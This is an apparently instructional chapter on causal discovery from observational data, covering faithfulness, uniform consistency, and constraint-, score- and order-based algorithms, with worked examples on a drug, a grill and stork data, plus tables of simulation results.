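*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that if an assumption is strong enough to make every counterfactual answerable from observations and experiments, no statistical procedure can verify it, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment. The paper's standard of verification is lenient. A series of tests on growing samples only has to keep the rate of false acceptances below some bound and eventually accept the hypothesis if it is true.

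Causal inference is still possible despite this theorem, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. The theorem concerns answering all questions without assumptions, and a modest assumption can be enough to answer a particular one. In the hospital example, knowing the graph was enough to calculate the effect of treatment from the records. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) derives bounds on how much information the answers at a higher level contain beyond those at a lower one.

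### Faithfulness and cancellation

Working backwards from the data to the graph requires faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. This can fail when two influences cancel. Kugler and colleagues give these equations, in which the noise terms are independent and have variance 1:

X₁ = N₁
X₂ = X₁ + N₂
X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + N₃

We can read X₁ as the severity of an illness, X₂ as the dose of a drug and X₃ as the symptoms a week later. Doctors give sicker patients more of the drug, and each unit of the drug reduces the symptoms by one unit. Substituting for X₁ and X₂ gives X₂ = N₁ + N₂ and X₃ = N₁ − N₂ + N₃, so the covariance of X₂ and X₃ is 1 − 1 = 0. Dose and symptoms are uncorrelated because the relief from a higher dose exactly offsets the more severe illness of the patients who receive it.

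If the noise is Gaussian, uncorrelated variables are independent. There are no other independences in this case, and the only graph that matches the pattern is the collider X₂ → X₁ ← X₃. Its fit is perfect, since the equation

X₁ = X₂/2 + X₃/3 + noise

reproduces the joint distribution exactly when the noise has variance 1/6. Yet every prediction about the dose is wrong. According to the collider, an extra unit of the drug makes the illness half a unit more severe and leaves the symptoms as they were. In fact it reduces the symptoms by one unit and does nothing to the severity.

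The usual defence of faithfulness is that such cancellation needs an exact coincidence. Suppose dose = a × severity + noise and symptoms = b × severity + c × dose + noise. Dose and symptoms are uncorrelated only if ab + c(a² + 1) = 0. The values of a, b and c that satisfy this equation form a surface, which has no volume, so coefficients drawn from a smooth distribution have probability zero of lying on it.

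But people sometimes choose coefficients to make influences cancel. If the doctors gave two units of the drug for each unit of severity, severity and symptoms would be uncorrelated. The doctors would have reason to choose this dose, because the drug is meant to keep symptoms down in the sickest patients. Faithfulness also fails when a variable depends on its parents without noise. On a day without wind, the gas level and the igniter completely determine the flame. The flame and the meat are then independent given those two variables, even though an arrow connects them.

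### Near-cancellation in finite samples

A more common difficulty is that a limited sample can't distinguish a correlation of zero from a very small one. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how often this matters for linear models with Gaussian noise. They generated random graphs and drew the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1. For each model, they considered every pair of variables, conditioned on every set of the others, and found the weakest dependence that the graph does not require to be zero. The table gives their results for ten-variable graphs in which each variable is joined to two others on average. The last column is a standard calculation for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection.

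| Size of correlation | Models with a weaker dependence than this | Records needed to detect a correlation of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all | about 800 |
| 0.01 | about 90% | about 80,000 |
| 0.001 | about 70% | about 8 million |

The shares are high partly because there are so many dependences to check. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 possible conditioning sets, which gives 11,520 correlations, any of which might come out close to zero. However, when Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulation with only the conditioning sets that matter to the PC algorithm, a widely used method based on independence tests, the shares fell only slightly, mostly for sparse graphs. The table does not give the share of graphs that a program would get completely wrong, because one missed dependence could affect only an arrow or two.

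Some of the weak dependences are due to weak arrows, which an analyst may not mind missing. In a tree, only one path joins any two variables, so influences cannot cancel, and excluding small coefficients removes most of the failures. Where many paths join the same variables, influences can cancel even if every arrow is strong, and Uhler and colleagues found that excluding small coefficients made hardly any difference in such graphs. The exact shares depend on drawing the coefficients uniformly, and would be higher if the distribution had more weight near zero and lower if it had more near −1 and 1.

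Knowing the order of the variables in time removes the difficulty. The analyst then only has to test whether each possible arrow has a coefficient of zero. In the drug example, a regression of symptoms on severity and dose would give the correct coefficient of −1 for the dose.

### What a guarantee about large samples means

A learning method is pointwise consistent if, whatever the true model, the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if the highest probability of a wrong answer, over all the models allowed by the assumptions, approaches zero. Only with a uniformly consistent method can someone choose in advance a sample size that keeps the probability of a wrong answer below a given level for every model.

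If one coefficient in the drug example changes very slightly, so that dose and symptoms have a correlation of 0.001, faithfulness holds and a pointwise consistent method will eventually find the right class. But with 10,000 records, the data look just like data from the collider, in which the dose has no effect on the symptoms. A sample of 100 million would reveal the correlation, but other coefficients would make it smaller still, so no sample size is large enough for every choice of coefficients.

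James Robins and three co-authors turned this into an impossibility theorem, restated in Zhang and Spirtes's *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012). Suppose the order of the variables is unknown and the analyst assumes only faithfulness and the independences implied by the graph. Then no test of whether an effect has a particular non-zero size is uniformly consistent, except tests that never settle on an answer. The proof uses pairs of models with arbitrarily similar data but effects that differ by a fixed amount.

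Pointwise consistency remains possible, but Kugler and colleagues argue that it is too easy to achieve to be a very useful standard. A programmer can run any search procedure alongside a method already known to be pointwise consistent and return whichever graph scores better. The combination is pointwise consistent however poor the search procedure is. They also think that researchers have kept their algorithms close to older ones so that the existing proofs still apply, and that programs that search more freely perform better.

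Zhang and Spirtes restore uniform consistency with a stronger assumption, λ-strong faithfulness. It requires every correlation that the graph does not force to be zero, including those that remain after conditioning on other variables, to be larger in size than a fixed positive number λ. They prove that the ordinary methods are then uniformly consistent for linear Gaussian models without hidden common causes, no matter how small λ is. But unlike violations of ordinary faithfulness, violations of strong faithfulness have nonzero volume. The table above gives the share of models that violate it for each value of λ, and these shares are large.

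Weaker assumptions leave more of the graph undecided. Zhang and Spirtes proposed assuming that a small correlation implies a small direct effect. This permits weak arrows, but a uniformly consistent method must then sometimes return no answer. In *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015), Spirtes and Zhang weakened strong faithfulness further, to an assumption that restricts only correlations among variables that are all joined to one another. The method can then determine fewer arrow directions, as *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) notes. Spirtes and Zhang were unsure whether their changes made the assumption much more likely to hold.

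### Choosing between untestable assumptions

Kugler and colleagues argue that researchers prefer some untestable assumptions to others by convention. Their main example is covariance-faithfulness, the assumption that the correlation between two variables, with or without conditioning on others, is zero exactly when the graph separates them. Like faithfulness, this assumption determines the equivalence class if there are no hidden common causes, but it has received far less attention.

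For Gaussian variables, faithfulness and covariance-faithfulness are equivalent, but in general neither implies the other. If the noise in the drug example is not Gaussian, dose and symptoms are dependent even though their correlation is zero, so faithfulness holds and covariance-faithfulness fails. In the earlier example of a cause that only reverses the sign of the noise, covariance-faithfulness holds and faithfulness fails, because every correlation is non-zero but one arrow joins two variables that are independent given the third.

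The argument that violations have no volume does not favour either assumption, because it was originally made for linear Gaussian models, where the two coincide. Covariance-faithfulness can also hold when the equations are nonlinear or the noise is not additive. This makes it useful for programs such as FLOP, which searches for the best-scoring graph using only variances and covariances. FLOP's developers presented it as a method for linear Gaussian models, but found that it worked about as well with non-Gaussian noise. Kugler and colleagues suggest that this is because the data were still covariance-faithful.

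Kugler and colleagues also list assumptions that are strong enough to determine the whole graph but that few researchers would accept at present. One is that the true graph is the only one in its equivalence class, and another is that each variable has a larger variance than its causes. Both are close to true in many standard benchmarks. Researchers do accept other strong assumptions, such as linear equations with non-Gaussian noise, and Kugler and colleagues see no stated principle for accepting some and rejecting others. They want researchers to compare assumptions openly, including when each one fails.

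One advantage of faithfulness over covariance-faithfulness is that it does not depend on the scale chosen for a variable. If an analyst replaces a variable by its logarithm, every independence remains but the correlations change, so data may be covariance-faithful on one scale and not on the other. This advantage disappears when a program only tests correlations, because its results then depend on covariance-faithfulness, whatever assumption its developers state.

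## Learning a graph from independence tests and from fit

With the meat included, the grill has four variables: gas level (X), igniter (Y), flame (Z) and meat (W). The true graph is X → Z ← Y with Z → W. It is the only member of its equivalence class, so under faithfulness a program with enough data can find every arrow. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, does so by elimination. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, go through the steps on a graph of this shape:

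1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge, which makes six edges.
2. Test each pair without conditioning on anything. Gas level and igniter are independent, so remove X–Y.
3. Test the remaining pairs given one neighbour, then given two, and so on. Gas level and meat are independent given the flame, as are igniter and meat, so remove X–W and Y–W. No other edge goes.
4. Look for colliders. X and Y are both neighbours of Z but not of each other, and they were independent without conditioning on Z. A mediator or common cause at Z would have made them dependent, so the arrows must be X → Z ← Y.
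5. Orient what is left without creating new colliders. An arrow from W to Z would make X → Z ← W a collider, but X and W became independent only given Z. So the arrow is Z → W.

The PC algorithm saves time by conditioning only on neighbours. If no arrow joins two variables, conditioning on the parents of one of them is enough to make the two independent. Those parents are still among its neighbours as long as every test so far has been right. When each variable has few neighbours, the conditioning sets stay small. Glymour and colleagues consider PC feasible for at least tens of thousands of variables if the graph is sparse and the tests are quick.

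### How one wrong test spreads

Suppose the four variables are linearly related, and the flame's correlation is 0.3 with the gas level, 0.6 with the igniter and 0.3 with the meat. The correlation between gas level and meat is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With 500 records, a test at the 5% level fails to detect a correlation of that size about half the time.

If the test misses the dependence between X and W, the program removes the edge X–W in step 2 and records that it did so without conditioning on the flame, Z. Removing the edge is correct. But because X and W are both neighbours of Z and were separated without conditioning on it, step 4 marks Z as a collider, X → Z ← W. The finished graph has the right three edges, but one of them wrongly points from the meat to the flame.

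A stricter significance level makes this mistake more likely, while a looser one makes the program keep more edges that should go. These are the chances for two of the tests in step 2:

| Significance level | Misses the dependence of gas level and meat | Finds a false dependence of gas level and igniter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 10% |
| 5% | 48% | 5% |
| 1% | 71% | 1% |

The false dependence leaves an edge between gas level and igniter. Unless a later test removes it, the flame no longer has two unconnected causes, and the program cannot orient any of the edges. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, argue from simulations that PC is rather insensitive to the significance level. That may be true on average over many edges, but not for an edge that depends on one borderline test.

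An error can also stop the program from running later tests. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) gives an example with five variables, X1 to X5, in which the program wrongly removes the edge between X3 and X4. X2 and X4 are independent given X1 and X3 together, but the program only conditions on sets whose members are all neighbours of the same variable in the pair. X1 is not a neighbour of X2, and after the mistake X3 is no longer a neighbour of X4. The program therefore skips the test that would have separated X2 from X4, and keeps a false edge between them. If the columns of the data set are in a different order, the program runs the tests in a different sequence and makes only the first mistake.

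In large problems, column order can seriously affect PC's output. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes in 63 samples, shuffling the columns 25 times. Each run found about 5,000 edges. About 1,500 of them appeared under every ordering, but some 2,000 appeared in half the orderings or fewer. When they used the graphs to predict which genes have large effects on others, the predictions were clearly better than chance for some orderings and no better for others. Their modified version, PC-stable, updates the lists of neighbours only after finishing all tests with conditioning sets of a given size, so the edges it finds don't depend on column order. It can still wrongly include or omit edges.

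Wrong test results can also contradict each other. For example, the tests might join four variables in a row, A–B–C–D, and find A independent of C and B independent of D without any conditioning. The first independence requires a collider at B, with an arrow from C to B, but the second requires a collider at C, with an arrow from B to C. Some software keeps whichever arrow it computed last. Colombo and Maathuis recommend drawing both arrowheads as a warning.

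### Allowing for hidden common causes

The same contradiction can arise when every test is right, if the data omit a common cause. Suppose a survey of countries records storks and births, along with pesticide use, which affects only storks, and access to contraception, which affects only births. It does not record land area:

pesticides → storks ← (area) → births ← contraception

Pesticides are independent of births, and storks are independent of contraception, so PC would have to point the edge between storks and births both ways. The FCI (Fast Causal Inference) algorithm allows this double-headed arrow, which represents a hidden common cause.

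FCI begins with the same elimination as PC but then puts a separate mark on each end of an edge:

- An arrowhead at B, on an edge between A and B, means that B does not influence A.
- A tail at A means that A influences B, perhaps through other variables.
- A circle means that the tests allow either.

As *Relational Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2025) explains, FCI puts an arrowhead or tail only where all graphs that fit the tests have the same mark. In the survey, it returns

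pesticides ○→ storks ↔ births ←○ contraception.

The double-headed arrow between storks and births correctly indicates that neither affects the other. The circle next to pesticides means that pesticides may affect storks, share a hidden cause with them, or both.

Applied to the grill, FCI gives gas level ○→ flame ←○ igniter and flame → meat. PC gave a definite arrow from the gas level to the flame only because it assumes that nothing hidden influences both. The arrow from the flame to the meat stays definite under FCI because the gas level and the meat tested as independent given the flame. If the flame and the meat had a hidden common cause, the flame would be a collider between that cause and the gas level, and conditioning on the flame would make the gas level and the meat dependent.

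Hidden causes also make the search longer, because two variables may be separable only by a set that includes variables adjacent to neither. FCI therefore adds a round of tests with larger candidate sets, as *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) found FCI infeasible for large graphs and introduced a faster variant, RFCI, that performed about as well in simulations. Better rules could not make FCI's output more precise. According to *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026), the original rules found every arrowhead that independence tests can determine, and six later rules did the same for tails.

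FCI is as vulnerable to wrong independence test results as PC, so a double-headed arrow in a graph learned from real data may come from either a hidden common cause or a wrong result.

### Scoring whole graphs

Score-based methods avoid separate verdicts on each independence. The usual score is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here n is the number of records, k is the number of parameters in the model, and L is the highest likelihood the graph can give the data. Lower is better. For linear models with Gaussian noise, the BIC is, apart from a constant, a sum with one term for each variable:

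n ln(variance its parents leave unexplained) + λ ln(n) × (number of parents)

The standard BIC has λ = 1, but many programs set λ to 2 to reduce the number of false arrows. With 1,000 records, adding a variable's first parent improves the score only if their correlation exceeds about 0.08 with λ = 1, or about 0.12 with λ = 2. The penalty therefore works much like the significance level, setting how strong a correlation must be to add an arrow.

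The score has the advantage of combining all the evidence about a graph. With the correlations assumed above and 500 records, the true grill graph scores about 21 points better on average than the one with the arrow from meat to flame. Both graphs have the same number of arrows, but the second implies that the meat is independent of both the gas level and the igniter. The meat's borderline correlation of 0.09 with the gas level is weak evidence against this, and its correlation of 0.18 with the igniter is stronger evidence.

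Greedy equivalence search, or GES, starts with no edges and repeatedly makes the addition that most improves the score, then removes edges for as long as that helps. It moves between equivalence classes and so does not have to choose arbitrarily among graphs that score the same. On the grill, the average gains before the penalty would be as follows:

1. GES first joins igniter and flame, for a gain of about 223 points. The direction is still open.
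2. It adds the gas level as a second cause of the flame, which gains 76 points. Adding it as an effect of the flame would gain only 47. This choice orients both edges.
3. It adds the meat as an effect of the flame for 47 points, since adding it as a third cause would gain only 26.

Any further arrow would gain about one point by chance and cost at least 6.2, so the search stops at the true graph.

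With unlimited data and under assumptions close to those of PC, GES always reaches the right class. With limited data it can stop at a local optimum, a graph that no single change improves although a better graph exists. In the extreme case of the two coins and their exclusive-or, which violate faithfulness, adding a single arrow doesn't improve the score, so GES stops at the empty graph it starts from.

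### Searching over orders

Newer programs search over orderings of the variables. Within each ordering, arrows may run only from earlier variables to later ones, so loops cannot occur and the program can choose each variable's parents separately. A wrong order usually needs extra arrows. For example, if the flame comes before the gas level and the igniter, the graph needs an arrow between those two because they are dependent given the flame. Moving the flame after both of them makes that arrow unnecessary and improves the score.

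*Fast Scalable and Accurate Discovery of DAGs Using the Best Order Score* (Andrews, Ramsey and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS (best order score search). BOSS takes each variable in turn, tries it in every position in the ordering and leaves it in the best one, until no move improves the score. A single move can change many arrows, which helps BOSS get past graphs where GES would get stuck. Andrews and colleagues tested it on up to 1,000 variables with an average of 20 neighbours each.

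FLOP (fast learning of order and parents) uses the same moves. Wienöbst, Henckel and Weichwald (2025), in *Embracing Discrete Search*, made it faster by reusing earlier calculations whenever a parent set changes by one variable. On dense graphs with 100 variables it was more than 100 times as fast as BOSS. They spend the time saved on restarts, in which the program swaps a few variables in the best order found so far and searches again. The table shows how often each method recovered exactly the right equivalence class from 1,000 simulated records in their tests:

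| True graph | PC | GES | BOSS | FLOP, no restarts | FLOP, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50 variables, about 200 arrows | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Alarm, a patient-monitoring network, 37 variables | 0% | 16% | 6% | 2% | 82% |
| Barley, 48 variables | 0% | 4% | 12% | 8% | 94% |
| Random with highly connected hubs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Exact recovery is a strict standard, since one wrong edge among 200 counts as failure. The ranking also depends on the graph. On chains of 50 variables, BOSS never recovered the exact graph, while GES did in 66% of runs and PC in 32%. Variables far apart in a chain are almost independent, so when BOSS starts from a random order, it tends to miss arrows that the order requires. FLOP avoids this by starting from an order that places strongly correlated variables next to each other, and it succeeded in 72% of runs without restarts.

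The result in the last row of the table has a different cause. With 100 restarts, FLOP found a graph that scored at least as well as the true one in 94% of runs, yet the graph was right in only 10%. Better search can't help if a wrong graph scores better than the true one. On a 109-variable network for diagnosing lymph-node disease, more restarts led to better scores and more wrong edges. Wienöbst and colleagues suspect that near-violations of faithfulness are the cause.

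The same thing happened on data generated from nonlinear equations, which the linear score does not describe. On a well-known set of real protein measurements, with 11 variables and 17 accepted arrows, the methods averaged between 11.7 and 14.2 wrong edges, and FLOP did no better than GES. Better search helps a lot in simulations that match the score's assumptions, but so far there is little sign that it helps elsewhere.

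These searches assume that no common causes are hidden. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) combines them with FCI, using BOSS to find a first graph and independence tests to refine it. It also reports high accuracy for a shortcut called LV-Dumb, which runs BOSS as if there were no hidden common causes and then converts the result to FCI's marks. Because BOSS always returns a graph without hidden causes, LV-Dumb can put circles on edges but never a double-headed arrow.

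### Turning the search into calculus

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced the search through separate graphs with a smooth optimisation problem. Their method, NOTEARS, describes a linear model of d variables by a d × d matrix W, whose entry in row i and column j is the weight of the arrow from variable i to variable j. A weight of zero means no arrow. The difficulty is to exclude loops, and for this they use the function

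h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d.

W∘W is W with its entries squared, so negative weights cannot cancel positive ones. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix exponential is the series exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …, where A is W∘W here. Each diagonal entry of Aᵏ is the total weight of all routes that leave a node and return to it after k steps. The identity matrix I adds d to the trace, so subtracting d leaves only the contribution from loops. h(W) is therefore zero if the graph has no loops and positive otherwise.

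With two variables and one arrow of weight 1,

W∘W = [0 1; 0 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The square of this matrix is zero, so exp(W∘W) = I + W∘W, whose trace is 2, and h = 2 − 2 = 0. With arrows of weight 1 both ways,

W∘W = [0 1; 1 0].

The square is now the identity matrix, so every even term of the series contributes to the trace:

h = 2(1 + 1/2! + 1/4! + …) − 2 ≈ 3.09 − 2 = 1.09.

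NOTEARS searches for the weights that minimize the squared error of predicting each variable from its parents, plus a penalty on large weights, subject to h(W) = 0. A standard solver gradually adjusts all the weights at once and increases the penalty on loops as it goes. The solver does not bring h exactly to zero. If one arrow has weight 1 and the reverse arrow has weight 0.0001, h is about 10⁻⁸, which is small enough for the solver to stop.

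Thresholding then sets all weights below a cutoff to zero. Zheng and colleagues used 0.3 in their experiments. This deletes the tiny reverse arrow and breaks the loop, but it also deletes any real arrow with a weight below 0.3. Weights depend on the units, so an effect of 0.5 per gram of a drug becomes 0.0005 per milligram and falls below the cutoff.

Changing a variable's units can even reverse the arrow that least squares selects. Suppose X has variance 1 and Y = X + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. With the arrow from X to Y, the unexplained variances are 1 for X and 1 for Y, a total of 2. With the arrow reversed, they are 2 for Y and 0.5 for X, a total of 2.5, so least squares selects the correct direction. If Y is recorded in units ten times as large, its values are divided by ten. The totals become 1.01 for the correct arrow and 0.52 for the reversed one, so least squares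 selects the wrong direction. The BIC adds up logarithms of the variances, so it gives the two arrows equal scores in either unit, as it should for two graphs in the same class.

The optimisation problem is also not convex, so the solver can stop at a local optimum, just as GES can. Wienöbst and colleagues tested DAGMA, a successor to NOTEARS, and found that FLOP's graphs had a lower value of the objective DAGMA minimises than DAGMA's own graphs did. Some of these methods' good results on simulated data came from the units of the simulated variables.

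In the largest recent comparison, Yi and colleagues ran twelve algorithms on more than 2,400 synthetic data sets that violated one of eight assumptions, for example through measurement error, missing values or hidden common causes. NOTEARS and related methods performed well in every scenario except the one that standardised the variables. In the other scenarios, the data kept their simulated units, which may account for part of the methods' apparent robustness. There is some evidence that these methods have an advantage on nonlinear data. A nonlinear version of DAGMA recovered graphs best in only one of the two nonlinear tests by Wienöbst and colleagues, and it needed over five minutes for 25 variables.

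### Choosing a method and recognising failure

The sizes below for PC, RFCI and GES apply to sparse graphs. The sizes for BOSS, FLOP and NOTEARS are the largest in the tests described above.

| Method | Main assumptions | Number of variables | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Faithfulness, a suitable independence test, no hidden common causes | Tens of thousands | Equivalence class, sometimes contradictory |
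| FCI | Faithfulness, a suitable independence test | Fewer than PC; RFCI for large graphs | Edges with arrowheads, tails and circles |
| GES | Faithfulness, a suitable score, no hidden common causes | Thousands | Equivalence class |
| Exact search | As for GES | About 30 | Best-scoring equivalence class |
| BOSS, FLOP | As for GES, usually with linear equations | 1,000 for BOSS, 500 for FLOP | Equivalence class |
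| NOTEARS | Linear equations, no hidden common causes, similar noise variances in the units used | 100 | One graph with weights |

NOTEARS returns a single graph even when the data determine only a class of graphs, so the data may not support all its arrows. For up to about 30 variables, exact search is possible and cannot get stuck in a local optimum. For more variables, FLOP is a reasonable first choice if the relations are roughly linear and hidden common causes are unlikely. In medicine and the social sciences, hidden common causes are usually likely, so FCI is more suitable because it uses circles to mark the arrow ends that the data leave undetermined.

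No method is best in every setting, so Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, ran eight algorithms on the same data, shuffling the columns 20 times, and treated disagreement between the algorithms as a sign of uncertainty. A simulated expert who could answer only a limited number of questions improved the combined graph more when asked about the disputed edges than when the questions were chosen without regard to disagreement.

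An analyst with only one algorithm can look for instability by resampling, or rerunning the algorithm on many random halves of the data and counting how often each edge appears. Glymour and colleagues describe a study of flowering time in the plant *Arabidopsis*, with 21,326 genes and only 47 samples. The researchers ran PC on 100 random halves and ranked the genes by how consistently they seemed to have a large effect. Five of the top 25 were already known to affect flowering. The researchers could test nine of the others in mutant plants, and four of those also affected flowering.

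Contradictory arrows are another warning. They become common in large graphs, and in tests by Wienöbst and colleagues with 500 variables, PC never returned a valid equivalence class. If the contradictions persist in most resamples, a hidden common cause is a more likely explanation than chance, and it makes sense to run FCI. Changing the units is an even easier check. Switching from grams to milligrams doesn't change the causes, so any arrows it adds, removes or reverses came from the measurement scale.

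A graph can pass these checks and still be wrong. Resampling exposes errors due to chance, but not those due to a false assumption, which will recur in every half of the data. If the survey of countries recorded only storks and births, PC would connect the two in nearly every resample, whatever units were used.

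## Orienting the remaining arrows without experiments

Independence tests stop at the equivalence class. Any further direction has to come from another assumption or another source of knowledge.

### The shape of the noise

Suppose X and the noise e are independent, each uniform between −1 and 1, and Y = X + e. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1 and leaves the residual Y − X = e, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of ½ and leaves the residual

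R = X − Y/2 = (X − e)/2.

Y and R are uncorrelated, because X and e have the same variance and their contributions to the covariance cancel. But Y and R are not independent. If Y is 2, then X and e must both be 1, so R is 0. If Y is 0, then e = −X, and R can be anywhere between −1 and 1. Only the regression from cause to effect has a residual independent of its input.

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), which Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, uses this asymmetry. It assumes linear equations, independent non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes. If these assumptions hold, the data determine the whole graph, not just its equivalence class. *DirectLiNGAM* (2011) orders the variables one at a time. It regresses all the other variables on each candidate, and a candidate has no parents exactly when it is independent of all the resulting residuals. The method puts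 that variable first, removes its effect from the others and repeats the search on the residuals.

The asymmetry disappears when X and e are both Gaussian. In the example, a scatter plot of X against e fills a square. Plotting Y against R turns the square 45 degrees into a diamond and rescales it, so the range of R depends on Y. If X and e are Gaussian with equal variances, their plot is a round cloud that looks the same after turning, so Y and R are independent. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) traces the general result to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which states that if two sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. X and e appear in both Y and R, so the backward regression can pass the test only if both are Gaussian.

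Nearly Gaussian noise is almost as bad. It may also be common, because a noise term represents all the omitted influences, and the sum of many small independent influences tends towards a Gaussian. In the uniform example, the squares of Y and R have a correlation of −0.43, which a test would usually detect with about 40 records. If X and e are each the sum of twelve independent uniform variables, the correlation shrinks to −0.03, and the same test needs about 12,000 records.

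A hidden common cause makes the residual depend on the predictor in both directions. Suppose storks = area + e₁ and births = area + e₂, where area, e₁ and e₂ have the same uniform distribution. Regressing births on storks leaves area/2 + e₂ − e₁/2, which shares two terms with storks. By symmetry, regressing storks on births leaves an equally dependent residual. An analyst who checks both would notice that neither direction fits, but a program that picks the direction with the weaker dependence would choose an arrow by chance.

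Arrows can also be oriented when the equations are nonlinear. An additive-noise model has the form Y = f(X) + e, where e is independent of X and f may be curved. Suppose Y = X³ + e, with e between −1 and 1. The vertical spread around the curve is constant, but the horizontal spread varies. If Y is 0, X can be anywhere from −1 to 1, whereas if Y is 8, X must lie between 1.91 and 2.08. A model from Y to X would need noise whose size changes with Y, so it can't be an additive-noise model. The method works even with Gaussian noise, and *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) describes the exceptional cases in which a model fits both ways, including a straight line with Gaussian noise. Later models allow the effect to be distorted after the noise is added, or the size of the noise to depend on the cause. *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model* (2012)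 recommends finding the equivalence class first and testing residuals only for the edges that remain undirected.

These methods only work if the regressions fit well. Ni points out that a poorly fitted curve can leave a residual that depends on the input even when the regression runs from cause to effect, and that a regression in the wrong direction may still predict very well.

Without further restrictions, any table of two categorical variables fits a model in either direction, so the table alone can't orient the arrow between them. Counts can be more informative. Suppose storms follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2 a month, so their variance is also 2. If each storm adds 3 to the expected number of insurance claims, and claims are Poisson given the number of storms, then claims have a mean of 6 but a variance of 6 + 9 × 2 = 24. The excess variance suggests that claims have a cause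 among the recorded variables. Ni warns that a hidden common cause or a wrong choice of distribution can also produce an excess.

### The cause-effect pairs

Researchers tested these methods on pairs of real variables whose causal direction seems obvious, such as the altitude and mean temperature of weather stations. On the first eight pairs, the post-nonlinear method was right every time, and the method in *Score-based Causal Learning in Additive Noise Models* (2013) was right on seven. The 2013 method's accuracy fell to 66% on a larger collection of 81 pairs.

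Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, expanded the collection to 100 pairs from 37 data sets. An additive-noise method, one of the best they tested, got 63% right, plus or minus 10 percentage points, compared with 50% for random guessing. They concluded that some methods detect a signal but that statistically significant results would require more pairs.

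They also assumed that one variable in each pair causes the other, without hidden common causes, feedback or selection. They note that in epidemiology and economics, researchers often know which way an arrow would point, and the usual problem is to find out whether a common cause explains the correlation instead. They do not claim that their methods can do this.

### Time order and expert knowledge

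An effect cannot precede its cause, so dates rule out many arrows. Analysts usually express this by sorting variables into tiers and forbidding arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. In the hospital example, knowing that severity comes before treatment and treatment before recovery reduces a class of six graphs to one. Ten variables that are all joined to one another allow 3,628,800 graphs, but only 32 remain if the analyst can sort the variables into five tiers of two.

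One known direction can also settle others. If tests have ruled out colliders in a 50-variable chain and the first variable is known to influence the second, every other arrow must point the same way, because any reversal would create a collider.

Time order does not rule out hidden common causes. A barometer falls before a storm, and if the records omit air pressure, a program given the correct tiers will draw an arrow from the barometer to the storm. Recorded dates can also be misleading. A cancer may cause weight loss months before a doctor records the diagnosis, and an analyst who sorts variables by recorded date would forbid the true arrow from cancer to weight loss.

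The data may not reveal such a mistake. Suppose the true graph is illness → dose → side effects, and the analyst wrongly forbids the first arrow. The program will return illness ← dose → side effects, which implies the same independences and fits the data just as well. A wrong prohibition can be detected only if it conflicts with a feature the tests can identify, such as a collider.

Experts can supply the arrows' directions when dates are missing, but they often disagree. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, describe a graph of Alzheimer's disease drawn by five experts whose individual graphs differed substantially. The final version kept any arrow that at least two of them supported.

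An expert judging which of two variables comes first has to consider only those two, but judging whether one directly influences the other means considering every other variable that might carry the influence. Tench and Demeester therefore asked their simulated expert only whether a chain of arrows leads from one variable to the other, and never used it to add an edge that the algorithms had not found.

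Forbidding some arrows can help even when most directions remain undecided. For a graph of bus delays in Sweden, experts had listed some arrows that must exist and others that cannot. Srivastava and colleagues ran the PC algorithm with suggestions from a language model, and 64% of the arrows it returned were right. Forbidding the arrows that experts had ruled out raised this to 70%, with no loss of true arrows. But the same lists were used to score the results, so part of the improvement was guaranteed.

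### Networks pretrained on simulated systems

Another approach is to train a neural network on simulated systems whose graphs are known, and then apply it to real data. AVICI, which Lars Lorch and colleagues published in 2022, was an early example. The training loop has four steps:

1. Draw a random graph and random equations for its variables.
2. Generate a data set from them.
3. Feed the whole data set to the network, which outputs a probability for every possible arrow.
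4. Compare these probabilities with the true graph, adjust the network's weights to reduce the error, and start again with a new graph.

After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network converts a new data set into a graph in a single pass.

Causal foundation models apply the same idea to effects. The simulator also replaces the equation for the treatment with a constant and records the result of this intervention (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026, *Causal Foundation Models*). The network receives only the observational data and learns to predict that result. Real data would be hard to train on because they never contain the same person's outcomes both with and without treatment.

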